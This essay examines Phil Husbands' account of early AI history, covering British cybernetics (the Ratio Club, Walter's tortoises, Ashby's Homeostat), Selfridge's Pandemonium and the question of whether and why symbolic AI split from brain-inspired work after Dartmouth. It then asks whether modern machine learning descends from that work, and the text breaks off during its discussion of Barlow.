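# Phil Husbands on cybernetics, symbolic AI and the split in AI's early history

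## Phil Husbands and the brain-inspired machines of the 1940s and 1950s

Phil Husbands is Research Professor of Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the University of Sussex. Much of his work is in evolutionary robotics, the design of robot controllers, and sometimes robot bodies, by repeated variation and selection. He also writes about the history of AI, particularly a group of British scientists who built or imagined brain-like machines in the decade after the Second World War.

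Husbands worked in AI before he wrote about its history. By his own account, he took a physics degree at Manchester in 1982, taught maths and physics for a time, and developed AI-based diagnostic systems for British Gas. From 1986 to 1989 he did a doctorate at Edinburgh on genetic algorithms, programs that improve a population of candidate solutions by selection and variation. He moved to Sussex in 1989 as a lecturer in AI, co-founded its Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems group in 1992, and set up a Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics with the neuroscientist Michael O'Shea in 1996. His *Selected Publications* lists several papers from the early 1990s on evolving controllers for robots that steer by sight.

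Most of the history is in four works from the same list: the encyclopedia entry "Machine Intelligence" (2006); *The Mechanical Mind in History* (2008), a volume he edited with the roboticist Owen Holland and the philosopher Michael Wheeler; a 2012 paper with Holland on the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch; and *Robots* (2021), a book for general readers.

In *Machine Intelligence*, Husbands argues that research on intelligent machines developed as one project with two aims, building artificial brains and finding out how natural ones work. After a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, programs that manipulate symbols came to dominate the field and "pulled it away from its biologically inspired origins". Since the late 1980s, he says, biologically inspired methods have returned to the centre. He wrote this in 2006, before today's many-layered neural networks became dominant, so he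 was referring to pattern-recognition networks and robots that adapt to real surroundings.

Husbands is part of this history, since the revival includes his own field. In *The Mechanical Mind in History*, Husbands, Holland and Wheeler (2008) write that they gave some prominence to British cybernetic thinkers whom others had often overlooked. Drawing attention to overlooked work is a good reason to compile a book, but that emphasis is also a reason to look closely at what the rediscovered machines actually did.

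Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book. Its central idea is feedback, which means using the result of an action to adjust the next one. A thermostat does this when it measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off, and a person does it when they correct their hand's path while reaching for a cup. Feedback that reduces an error is called negative feedback.

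An artificial neural network is a system of simple connected units whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections. McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published the founding paper on such networks in 1943. Symbolic AI instead builds intelligence from programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. A symbolic geometry program, for instance, might store the statement that two lines are equal and derive further statements from it. This contrast was less sharp in the 1940s than it is now. McCulloch said in 1948 that he and Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine", the abstract computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing defined in 1936. Husbands and Holland (2012) quote the remark in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* as evidence of Turing's influence on American cybernetics.

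### The Ratio Club

The Ratio Club was a British dining club for people interested in cybernetics. Husbands and Holland reconstructed its history in *The Ratio Club* (2008) from letters, private notebooks and interviews with surviving members. John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, thought of the club in July 1949, and it first met in a basement room of the hospital on 14 September, with McCulloch as guest speaker. The philosopher Margaret Boden dates McCulloch's talk to December, but Ashby's journal supports the earlier date. At meetings, members ate, drank beer, heard one or two speakers and argued.

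The club began with seventeen members. Turing, the mathematician Philip Woodward and the vision scientist William Rushton joined soon afterwards, and the statistician Jack Good became the twenty-first and last member. They met regularly until the end of 1954, twice in 1955, and once more for a reunion in November 1958, which nine attended.

Bates made two rules. Members had to be people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and none could be a professor. The second rule protected junior scientists from having to argue in front of their superiors, and Bates expected any member who became a professor to resign. This rule held when the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed the anatomist J. Z. Young, and the statistician and anatomist D. A. Sholl wrote to Bates in protest because Young was the head of his department. The first rule was applied less strictly, and John Westcott,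 a control engineer, was invited after spending a year in Wiener's laboratory.

The boast about Wiener had some substance. Britain did little biological research for the war effort, so most of its biologists went to work on radar and communications, where they learned electronics and the mathematics of signals. To a biologist, a radar set looked like a kind of artificial sense organ. Engineers who worked on automatic gun aiming learned how closely sensing and acting depend on each other. The psychologist Kenneth Craik, who worked on gunnery, had already proposed in 1943 that the mind is a machine that builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. He died in an accident in 1945. Many members of the club greatly admired him, and at the first meeting someone proposed naming it after him.

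The British club focused mainly on the brain sciences. According to Husbands and Holland's short biographies, at least twelve of its twenty-one members were psychiatrists, psychologists or nervous system researchers, and the engineers and mathematicians mostly framed their talks around what their work might explain about brains. The American group also had brain scientists, including McCulloch, but it leaned further towards mathematics, with Wiener, John von Neumann, Claude Shannon and Pitts. It then spread into the social sciences through the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson and others. The British club stayed closer to its original subject, the mechanisms that produce intelligent behaviour in animals and machines.

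The Ratio Club's influence is harder to establish because it kept no detailed record of its meetings, while the Americans published edited transcripts of several of theirs, the Macy conferences. Whatever influence the club had must have passed through its members. The best testimony comes from Horace Barlow, a doctoral student in 1949 and later a leading neuroscientist, who told Husbands in 2001 that he saw much of his later work "as flowing from those evening meetings". Woodward and Westcott enjoyed the evenings but felt that they had given more than they got. Recollections fifty years old are weak evidence. There is stronger evidence of the members' ability, since they wrote 14 of the 22 full papers from the first London Symposium on Information Theory, held in 1950, but they might have done the same work without the club.

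### Grey Walter's tortoise

W. Grey Walter studied the electrical activity of the brain at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. Between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949 he built two small three-wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. He traced the idea to a wartime conversation with Craik about goal-seeking missiles and scanning.

A working model of the brain with ten thousand million units was out of the question, so Walter asked whether complex behaviour might depend less on the number of units than on how richly they connect. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) recounts that Walter counted seven modes of behaviour for two cells, A and B: both silent, only A active, only B active, both active independently, A driving B, B driving A, and each driving the other, so that behaviour alternates. For a thousand cells, Walter put the number of possible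 wirings at about 10 to the power 300,000.

The tortoise was Walter's experiment, and *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to his book *The Living Brain* (1953), lists its working parts: two sensors, two "nerve cells" and two motors. One sensor is a photocell fixed to the steering column, so it always points the same way as the single front driving wheel. The other is a switch that closes when the rubber-mounted shell touches something or tilts on a slope. One motor drives the front wheel, and the other turns the steering column round and round in one direction.

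The tortoise's two nerve cells are electronic valves, each working a relay, an electrically operated switch. Each relay powers the driving motor when on and the steering motor when off. Relay one can deliver only about half power, while relay two delivers full power. Which relay is on determines nearly everything the tortoise does.

| Condition | Relay one (half power) | Relay two (full power) | Movement |
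|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | On: drives | Off: steers | Creeps forward in loops while the photocell sweeps the room |
| Moderate light | On: drives | On: drives | Stops turning and runs at full speed towards the light |
| Bright light | Off: steers | On: drives | Runs at full speed but swerves away |
| Shell touches an obstacle | Alternates | Alternates | Switches between turning hard and pushing hard until free |

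The photocell and the wheel point the same way, so the steering stops when the wheel faces the lamp, and the tortoise needs no map or calculation of direction. When the tortoise hits an obstacle, the shell switch feeds the amplifier's output back to its input, and the circuit starts to oscillate between the states for darkness and bright light. While it oscillates, the tortoise no longer homes in on light, so a lamp behind a chair leg cannot hold it against the leg. The tortoise also does not get stuck between two equally bright lamps, because the sweeping photocell comes to one of them first.

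The tortoise's most famous behaviour came from a small headlamp that lit only while the steering motor ran. In front of a mirror, the photocell detected the lamp's reflection and the steering stopped, which turned the lamp off. Once the reflection disappeared, the steering and lamp came back on and the cycle repeated, making the tortoise flicker and jig. Walter wrote that in an animal this "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness", but nothing in the circuit represents the tortoise to itself. The episode is better evidence for a point he had made with his seven modes, that an observer cannot always tell how a system's parts affect one another just by watching, and has to interfere with the system to find out.

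The tortoise showed that a very simple circuit in a body, placed in a room with lamps and furniture, can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Its performance was more uneven than the legend suggests. Holland studied the only known film of the first two tortoises, a BBC newsreel item from about 1950. He found that one tortoise's obstacle response did not work, that part of the film runs at double speed, and that someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering so that she would run straight into her recharging hutch. The first pair needed frequent attention, and in 1951 Walter's technician, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, built six sturdier tortoises.

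The tortoise could not learn. Walter had listed thirteen animal-like attributes that he wanted in a model, and Holland points out that six of them, including memory and learning, belong to a separate circuit called CORA (conditioned reflex analogue). Boden explains in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that if a signal that normally triggered no response repeatedly came just before one that did, CORA would in time respond to the first signal alone, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell. Walter connected CORA to a tortoise's circuitry but never built it into one. Boden adds that professional scientists commonly dismissed the tortoises as toys for almost thirty years, partly because of the newspaper publicity and partly because Walter never set out their theoretical implications at length.

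### Ashby's Homeostat

Ashby was director of research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester. He wanted to explain how animals adapt. He started from the fact that an animal can live only if certain quantities, such as body temperature and blood sugar, stay within limits. He called these quantities essential variables. In his theory, adaptation is whatever brings them back within limits after a disturbance. The Homeostat, which he finished in 1948, demonstrated the theory.

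It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angle by which a magnet swung from its central position was that unit's variable. Every unit sent the other three a current in proportion to its own magnet's deviation, and the incoming currents together pushed the receiving magnet round. If x₂, x₃ and x₄ are the deviations of the other three magnets, the push on the first is roughly

push on magnet 1 = a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

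where each a is a setting that fixes how strongly, and in which direction, one unit acts on another. With some settings a disturbance dies away and the magnets return to the centre. With others each swing feeds the next and the magnets run to their limits.

Ashby's new idea was to add a second feedback loop that changed the settings themselves. When a magnet went out of bounds, a switching circuit changed the settings to new, effectively random values, and kept changing them until every magnet stayed within bounds. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. To demonstrate it, he would reverse one of the connections by hand, which made the machine unstable, and then let it run until it reached settings that worked with the reversed connection.

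If each unit has *k* switch positions, four units have *k*⁴ combined settings. Ashby's machine is usually said to have had 25 positions per switch, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 settings. A fifth unit would raise this to 9,765,625. The time the machine takes to find a stable setting depends on what share of these settings is stable. It did settle in front of audiences, so that share must have been large enough for the search to finish during a demonstration.

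The Homeostat's way of adapting becomes impractical as the number of units grows. Suppose each unit has an even chance of landing on an acceptable setting, and all of them must do so at the same time. Four units then need 16 trials on average, ten need 1,024, and a hundred need about 10³⁰, which no machine could carry out. If each unit could instead keep a good setting once it had found one, while the rest went on trying, a hundred units would finish in about eight rounds. But in the Homeostat every unit acts on every other, so a change in one can upset a unit that had already settled. A brain that adapted in this way would need some means of preserving partial success.

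Ashby's contemporaries saw problems here, though not all saw the same one. W. E. Hick, a Cambridge psychologist and later a fellow member of the Ratio Club, wrote to him in 1947 that he was "not entirely happy" with the claim that random changes would eventually hit on a stable arrangement. Ashby answered that he had no rigorous proof but little doubt that it was true in practice. The Homeostat settled the dispute only for four units.

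Ashby's reception in America was rougher. At the Macy conference of 1952, the engineer Julian Bigelow said that Ashby's machine might be a fine replica of something, "but heaven only knows what". Pitts remarked that a list of random numbers was no better than any other list for setting the machine's resistors, and Ashby largely agreed. After Ashby's second talk, on whether a chess machine could outplay its designer, another participant, Wiesner, objected that a random search wastes time by trying the same thing twice. Ashby later conceded in his journal that his emphasis on randomness in the chess paper had been misplaced. But avoiding repeats only halves the average search. If only one setting in 390,625 were right, random trials with repeats would take 390,625 attempts on average, and an orderly search about half that. Each added unit multiplies the number of settings by 25, which far outweighs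 this saving.

Bigelow's complaint is stronger when applied to learning. Husbands writes that the Homeostat "exhibited a form of learning", and it did change its organisation in response to failure. But each reset discarded the old settings, so if an earlier situation came back, the machine had to search from scratch. Ashby later built a larger device of randomly connected parts to explore learning, but never developed it far enough to demonstrate his theories fully.

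In 2008 Husbands and Holland credited Ashby with introducing, in 1940, the idea that the nervous system corrects itself by negative feedback, three years before Wiener and his colleagues. In 2012 they qualified this, writing that Ashby's early equations allowed for feedback loops but that he did not refer to feedback mechanisms explicitly until he developed his later theory. In November 1946 Turing wrote to Ashby, advising him to run his experiments on the ACE, a digital computer then being designed, "instead of building a special machine". Turing added that models of the brain interested him more than the practical uses of computing, so for him, at least, studying brains and writing programs belonged together. Ashby built the special machine because no such computer yet existed.

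### Selfridge's Pandemonium

Oliver Selfridge left Britain at fourteen and later studied with Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the mid-1950s he developed Pandemonium, a system that learned to recognise visual patterns, including letters and numerals. Husbands describes it as a layered network of processing units that worked in parallel, with feature detectors that responded only to particular visual stimuli. Barlow had recently proposed that animal eyes contain such detectors.

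Selfridge called the units demons, hence the name. The lowest layer holds the image. Each unit in the next layer looks for one feature, say a horizontal bar or a closed loop, and signals how strongly that feature is present, and all of them work at once. Above them sits one unit for each possible answer. The unit for the letter A adds up the signals from the feature detectors, giving each a weight according to how much that feature counts for or against an A:

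score for A = (weight₁ × feature₁) + (weight₂ × feature₂) + …

A single unit at the top picks the answer with the highest score. A and H both have a crossbar, so the system needs another feature to tell them apart, such as strokes that meet at the top. The detector for that feature should have a large positive weight for A and a negative weight for H. The system learns by adjusting the weights so that the right answer wins more often.

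Neither of the British machines could do this. The tortoise had fixed responses and the Homeostat did not keep what it had found, whereas Pandemonium kept its weights and improved them from one example to the next. It could also recognise a badly drawn character, because its answer rested on many partial signals and no single signal had to be right.

Pandemonium's weak point was its detectors. If no detector distinguishes two characters, adjusting the weights will not help, so someone has to supply useful detectors at the start. Selfridge proposed discarding detectors that contributed little and making new ones by altering or combining the good ones, a small scheme of variation and selection. Pandemonium had no body and nothing to keep in balance. It sorted patterns into classes, which may be why people with quite different aims could use it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who demonstrated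 a symbolic reasoning program at Dartmouth in 1956, drew on aspects of Selfridge's work.

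## Whether AI split from cybernetics in 1956, and why

Husbands' account of the split starts with Kenneth Craik's idea that the mind predicts events by running small models of the world. A driver, for example, can judge whether a gap is wide enough by picturing the car going through it before trying. Walter's tortoise had no such model and could only respond to the light or obstacle in front of it.

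According to Husbands, John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, proposed building Craik's models out of symbols on the digital computers then becoming available. At the 1956 workshop that McCarthy organised with Marvin Minsky, Newell and Simon demonstrated a symbolic program that solved mathematical problems. Husbands calls the work that followed "more abstract, software bound", and says that for a while the term "artificial intelligence" referred only to this kind of work. He says little about why it took over. The closest he comes to a cause is the financial and industrial support that the American movement won in the 1960s.

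In the preface to *The Mechanical Mind in History*, Husbands and colleagues warn that a science that loses its history suffers "unhelpful distortions, wrong turns, and dead ends". They do not call symbolic AI a wrong turn there, though Husbands' description of a field pulled away from its origins suggests that view. Whether that view is fair depends on what the symbolic researchers had to offer and whether they really broke away from cybernetics in 1956.

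### The Dartmouth proposal

In early 1955 McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer seminar of about ten people. He met the foundation's director of biological and medical research to discuss it, according to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. McCarthy signed the formal proposal with Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM engineer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) began from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

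The proposers listed seven topics: automatic computers, the use of language, "neuron nets", the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and randomness in creative thinking. Neural networks were on the programme from the start. The proposers credited earlier work on them to McCulloch and Pitts, Minsky, and Ratio Club member Albert Uttley, among others. They thought this work had produced partial results and needed more theory. The topic closest to symbolic AI is language, where they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. None of the seven topics mentions Craik or internal models, so they give no evidence that McCarthy owed something to Craik.

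Two of the four signatories had worked on neural networks. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets and had written his Princeton doctoral thesis on them. Rochester had simulated neural networks on computers to test theories in neurophysiology.

In *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell writes that mathematicians, psychologists, neuroscientists, programmers and electrical engineers attended the 1956 meeting. McCarthy later complained that they all stubbornly pursued the ideas they had brought. Mitchell judges that the meeting did not produce the advances its organisers had hoped for, but did distinguish the new field from related efforts. This supports 1956 as the date of a new name and a new grouping, but is much weaker support for it as the date when researchers turned away from brains.

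### What the symbolic researchers had to offer

Newell and Simon's program was the Logic Theorist, which they wrote with J. C. Shaw. It looked for proofs in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", using the axioms of Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. About six months before Dartmouth, Simon told his students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column on early AI in Communications of the ACM, points out that they had only simulated the program on paper by then.

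The program worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, C. It searched its list of axioms and proved theorems for one of the form "if B then C". If it found one, proving B would be enough, so B became a subproblem. If B followed at once from something on the list, the proof was complete. If not, B joined a queue, and the program eventually treated it as it had treated C. It also used heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search but don't guarantee success, such as dropping subproblems that were probably false. HBCSE's *Simulating human thinking*, a teaching text, reports that the program proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, one of them more elegantly than Russell and Whitehead had.

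All this was meant to avoid trying every possibility. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky estimated that a complete search of chess would involve about 10¹²⁰ move choices, too many for any improvement in hardware to make manageable. Ashby's Homeostat, with its random resets, had run into the same combinatorial explosion. Minsky praised Ashby's discussion of the search problem but doubted that ultrastability was a useful notion, because it seemed to him little more than a machine's tendency "to search until something stops it". The Logic Theorist could at least use the structure of a problem to choose where to look next.

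Minsky wrote that the program was not a brilliant success by human standards, that its extra heuristics did little to improve its general efficiency, and that its performance depended on the order in which it was given problems. The logician Hao Wang had shown that exhaustive methods could prove the same theorems with far less computation, and would never miss one. Minsky replied that Newell, Shaw and Simon cared less about these theorems than about how to solve difficult problems in general. Wang's method could not use earlier results, so Minsky expected its performance to degrade quickly as problems became more complex.

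This defence is reasonable, but it means that symbolic AI must be judged on harder problems, where its record is mixed. According to Communications of the ACM, Newell and Simon's techniques disappointed when they extended them in a successor, the General Problem Solver. Later theorem provers did far better, using methods that were not presented as resembling human thought. Newell and Simon nevertheless held that any machine able to process symbols has what general intelligence requires, and that nothing can be intelligent without this ability. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *From Tools to Theories*, call this the physical symbol system hypothesis. Because the hypothesis covered all minds, the Logic Theorist was weak evidence for it.

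The case for working on digital computers was much stronger. McCarthy and colleagues argued that if a machine can do a job, someone can program a computer to simulate that machine. Turing had advised Ashby to use a computer this way in 1946. A researcher with a program can also remove one part, run it again and see what changes. Minsky singled out Arthur Samuel's checkers program because Samuel had run it with and without various heuristics and could compare the results. Such tests were harder to do with Walter's first tortoises, which were difficult to keep working.

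However, this argument is only a reason to use digital computers instead of purpose-built hardware. A computer can simulate a neural network as readily as it can run a logic program, and Rochester had already simulated one, so the argument gives no reason to prefer symbols to neurons. The symbolic researchers needed a separate argument against networks, and Minsky had one, which he called the credit-assignment problem.

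A machine that makes a million decisions during a chess game and then learns only that it won has to work out which decisions deserve the credit. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works if the decisions contribute more or less independently, but in a hard problem they do not. Minsky's example was a learning system by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write 64-instruction computer programs. Whenever a program worked, the system made each of its instructions more likely to appear in the same place. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction is only good in combination with others, but the system rewarded instructions one at a time. A program that divides its task into subgoals, as the Logic Theorist did, can assign credit at each subgoal. Minsky had the impression that many people working on random neural nets did not feel the urgency of this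 problem.

Minsky was right about the networks of 1961, but wrong if he thought the difficulty was inherent to networks. Back-propagation, a training method of the 1980s, later gave networks with several layers a workable way to share out credit and blame. The two styles also still overlapped considerably in his own survey, where two of the five main areas were pattern recognition and learning. He called Selfridge's papers a major influence on pattern recognition, and he analysed a network whose units he matched one by one with Selfridge's demons. Samuel's program, which Minsky thought the best game player of its day, learned by adjusting the weights of features of the board, much as Pandemonium adjusted the weights of features of a letter.

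### Why cybernetics lost ground

*John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’*, a page of links, reproduces a book review in which McCarthy gave his own reason decades later. He wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. This is direct evidence that McCarthy meant the name to separate AI from cybernetics. But he was speaking for himself, long afterwards, and in the same passage he reported that Minsky did not acknowledge Wiener's influence but did acknowledge that of McCulloch and Pitts, who were as much a part of cybernetics as Wiener was.

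University departments could keep people apart for twenty years, which a name alone would not have done. Communications of the ACM dates the firm boundaries to the 1960s, when AI grew up inside the new computer science programmes. Newell recalled that researchers on "continuous" systems, meaning neural networks and related systems, ended up in electrical engineering, and the AI people in computer science. Newell, Simon, McCarthy and Minsky founded the three leading American centres, at what are now Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT, and were among the first eleven people to win the Turing Award, the main prize in computing. When one side controls the training of students in this way, a difference of taste can become a division between fields.

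Most people explain the split by money. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, told this explanation as a fairy tale in his essay for *Daedalus*' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988). In the tale, cybernetics had two daughters, one who built models of the mind from neurons and another who used computer programs, and they got on well until the early 1960s. Then a rich new monarch appeared, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The programming sister wanted all his money, so she sent two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill the other. Papert was mocking an account that supporters of neural networks had made popular, so he was not claiming that it happened this way.

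Military funding as such cannot explain the split, because both sides had it. *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) recounts that Wiener did his wartime work on predicting the paths of aircraft for the US government's defence research committee, and Minsky acknowledged support from the army, navy and air force in his 1961 paper. The funding explanation holds only if the new agency favoured symbolic proposals over comparable network ones and network researchers gave up as a result.

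### The perceptron and the 1969 book

The perceptron is hard to reconcile with a split in 1956, because Frank Rosenblatt published his main paper on it in 1958. It was a neural network for recognising patterns. Units connected to random points on an artificial retina added some of their inputs, subtracted others and fired if the result passed a threshold. A final stage weighted the signals from these units to produce an answer, and the machine learned by adjusting these weights.

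Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) proved limits on what such machines can do. The simplest limit concerns a unit that takes its two inputs directly, each of them 0 or 1, and has to say yes when they differ. It says yes when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where the w's are weights and t is the threshold. When both inputs are 0 the sum is 0 and the answer must be no, so t cannot be negative. When only the first input is 1 the answer must be yes, so w₁ is greater than t, and by the same reasoning so is w₂. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also says yes when both inputs are 1. That is the wrong answer, and no choice of weights avoids it.

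Adding a unit between input and output removes the obstacle if the unit fires only when both inputs are 1 and has a strong negative weight. The difficulty is getting a network to develop such a unit on its own. Papert described a later network that learned this task, but only after 2,232 training cycles, and he left readers to decide whether to be impressed that it learned or that it was so slow.

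The book's effect is harder to establish than its mathematics. An Open University course text, written by someone who worked in AI in the mid-1980s, says it killed most research on neural computing for fifteen years. In his *Daedalus* essay, Papert admits to "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and says that part of the drive came from seeing money and effort go into what he considered misguided applications of networks. He adds that most of the motivation was more fundamental, that over half the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do, and that people took it as proof of far more than it showed. The Open University text quotes Papert's admission together with "Money was at stake", a remark he made some pages later about AI in general, which makes the admission sound more mercenary than it was.

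Minsky had reached his verdict by 1961, when he wrote in a survey that randomly connected nets of this kind could "probably never" recognise the class of figures that have two separate parts. The 1969 book supplied proofs for an opinion he had already published. A citation analysis that Communications of the ACM reports also fits a gradual change. Neural network work was more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but researchers cited it much less than symbolic work in the 1970s and 1980s. The balance therefore shifted somewhere in between. This is strong evidence against a sudden break in 1956, but it doesn't distinguish between the funding of the early 1960s and the 1969 book as causes.

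### Weaknesses inside cybernetics

Malapi-Nelson rejects outside causes such as lack of funding and attributes the trouble to the theory itself. In his account, Ashby stretched the idea of a machine to cover learning and adaptation, which proved hard to mechanise. Von Neumann found serious limitations in the McCulloch–Pitts model of the brain and looked for an alternative. In his last, unfinished lectures, he asserted that real neurons mix analogue and digital mechanisms, so they are not equivalent to the model's on-off switches.

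The dates give Malapi-Nelson some support. He puts the decline of cybernetics about a decade after its beginnings in the early 1940s, before Dartmouth and the creation of the new defence agency. The last Macy conference was in 1953, and the Ratio Club had held most of its meetings by July of that year. If cybernetics was already losing momentum, McCarthy had less to defeat than Husbands' account suggests. But theoretical troubles of this kind cannot fully explain the decline of neural networks, which were most prominent several years later.

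The Open University text suggests that cybernetics had plainer weaknesses. It spread across so many disciplines that it was hard to sustain, it aimed at understanding more than at useful machines, and the computers of the time may have been too weak for it. Papert disputed the last point for neural networks. He wrote in 1988 that the influential new demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If he was right, network research lacked ideas and people willing to look for them, and his own book may have discouraged some of those people.

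### The Lighthill report

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a report on AI for the Science Research Council, which funded much of the work in Britain. Husbands treats the report as a blow to machine intelligence in general, after which many leading British researchers left for the United States. It doesn't belong in the story of the split, because the two sides in the dispute over it were not cybernetics and symbolic AI.

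Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, explains that Lighthill approved of factory automation and of using computers to study psychology and the nervous system. He criticized the research in between, which he thought was mostly aimed at building intelligent robots and had achieved little. So he was most favorable to the study of brains and most critical of AI as a field in its own right. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, whose Edinburgh group Husbands credits with keeping a more cybernetic style alive, sided with Lighthill. He had always regarded AI as a tool for understanding the brain, and he coined the term "cognitive science" in his response. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh department, defended its work and asked for more money.

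The council had its own motives. Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers, and Bushell, drawing on the historian Jon Agar, notes that Lighthill received a strong steer about what the report should find. The quarrel was about whether AI deserved separate funding at all, not about symbolic AI versus neural networks, and it came long after the events it would have to explain.

### What would settle it

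In a 1987 note, *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy gave his opinion on how far the meeting was the beginning of AI. He added that he was working from memory and that the question needed a historian. The competing explanations for the split imply different dates and should have left different evidence in the archives.

| Explanation | When brain-inspired work should lose ground | Records that would support it |
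|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's boundary and the new departments | From 1956, faster as departments form in the 1960s | Hiring files and course lists that leave out cybernetic work |
| Choices by military funders | Early 1960s, mainly in the United States | Refusals of network proposals while comparable symbolic ones succeed |
| *Perceptrons* | After 1969 | Referees' reports that cite the book; researchers who change subject after it |
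| Weaknesses inside cybernetics | From the early 1950s, whatever the funding | Researchers who abandon well-funded projects because they are stuck |

Citation counts by year would narrow the dates, but citations can reflect funding as well as ideas, so the grant files matter more. Researchers' careers would be the best evidence, because if people who still had funding left neural networks before 1969, neither the funders nor the book drove them out. A comparison with Britain would also help. The Edinburgh department depended on the Science Research Council rather than the American military, and network research continued there while it declined in the United States. This is weak evidence that American funding mattered, since it comes from a single department.

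## Whether present-day machine learning continues the early work

Edinburgh is also part of Husbands' account of how brain-inspired research survived. *Machine Intelligence* connects the neural network group there to Geoffrey Hinton, who earned his doctorate in that group and later helped develop back-propagation, the method used to train nearly all of today's neural networks. If this connection holds, modern machine learning, in which a system improves at a task by adjusting to data or experience, descends from the early work.

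The links through people, ideas and aims are worth checking separately, because a laboratory can train someone who then rejects its ideas, and engineers can use an idea for purposes its inventors never had.

### From Edinburgh to Hinton

Longuet-Higgins led the Edinburgh group, and David Willshaw was his doctoral student. Their main invention was the associative net, a memory that stores pairs of things, such as names and telephone numbers. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Willshaw traced the idea to holograms. If you cut a piece off a hologram, the rest can still reproduce the whole image. The psychologist Karl Lashley had found signs that brains also spread each memory over many places.

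Suppose a name turns on input lines 1 and 4, and the matching number turns on output lines 2 and 3. The net switches on the four connections between them and leaves them on, so it stores the pair after one showing. When the name comes up again, every output line that gets a signal from both inputs fires, so lines 2 and 3 fire again. As the net stores more pairs, more connections are on, and eventually the wrong lines fire too. The group worked out how much a net could hold before this happened.

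Unlike the associative net, the perceptron compared its answer with the right one. Willshaw calls the perceptron, not his own associative net, the forerunner of today's deep learning, which uses networks with many layers.

Hinton's 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh further weakens the case for continuity. He arrived there in 1972, at about the time Longuet-Higgins gave up on neural networks. Terry Winograd's thesis, on a program that followed English instructions about toy blocks, had helped convince Longuet-Higgins that symbolic AI was the right approach. Longuet-Higgins spent years trying to talk Hinton out of networks, often in shouting matches, and Hinton kept asking for another six months. Hinton remembers only Willshaw as a believer in networks, though Aaron Sloman, a visiting fellow, took Hinton seriously.

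Hinton and Willshaw disagree about the influence of Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons. Hinton recalls nearly everyone citing it against him, while Willshaw doubts that it played an important role at Edinburgh. Both may be right about their own experience, since Willshaw's net was not a perceptron and Hinton was trying to get beyond perceptrons.

Hinton also brought ideas with him. His application, which Willshaw saw, already contained a design for an associative memory network, although Hinton knew of no earlier one. One of the first things he read at Edinburgh was a book by Frank Rosenblatt, the American inventor of the perceptron. Edinburgh gave him a place, a computer and a well-informed opponent. Husbands has the places and people right, but his account suggests that the school passed on its approach, which its head had abandoned.

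Donald Michie, who worked with Turing during the war, may provide a stronger British link between the early work and present-day machine learning. In the early 1960s Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player from about 300 matchboxes, one for each position, with coloured beads for the possible moves. He drew a bead to choose a move, added beads for the moves that led to a win and removed beads after a loss. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. According to Willshaw, the Americans who developed the method always credited Michie with having the idea first. DeepMind, the company whose programs mastered Go and Atari games, relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

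### Barlow, Uttley and Turing

The description of *The Mechanical Mind in History* on Husbands' publications page refers to "the unrecognized origins of ideas now central to artificial intelligence". Calling something an origin is a stronger claim than saying it resembles what came later, because two groups can reach the same idea separately.

Horace Barlow used Claude Shannon's information theory to describe what the senses do. In Shannon's measure, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rare events carry more than common ones. Barlow proposed that the nervous system recodes its signals to remove redundancy, the part of a message that the receiver could have predicted.

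If two neighbouring light receptors are each on half the time and agree 90% of the time, together they carry about 1.47 bits. Two independent receptors would carry 2 bits, but here the first largely predicts the second. One nerve that copies the first receptor and another that fires only when the two receptors disagree can carry the same information. The second nerve fires only 10% of the time, and its firing marks something worth noticing, such as an edge.

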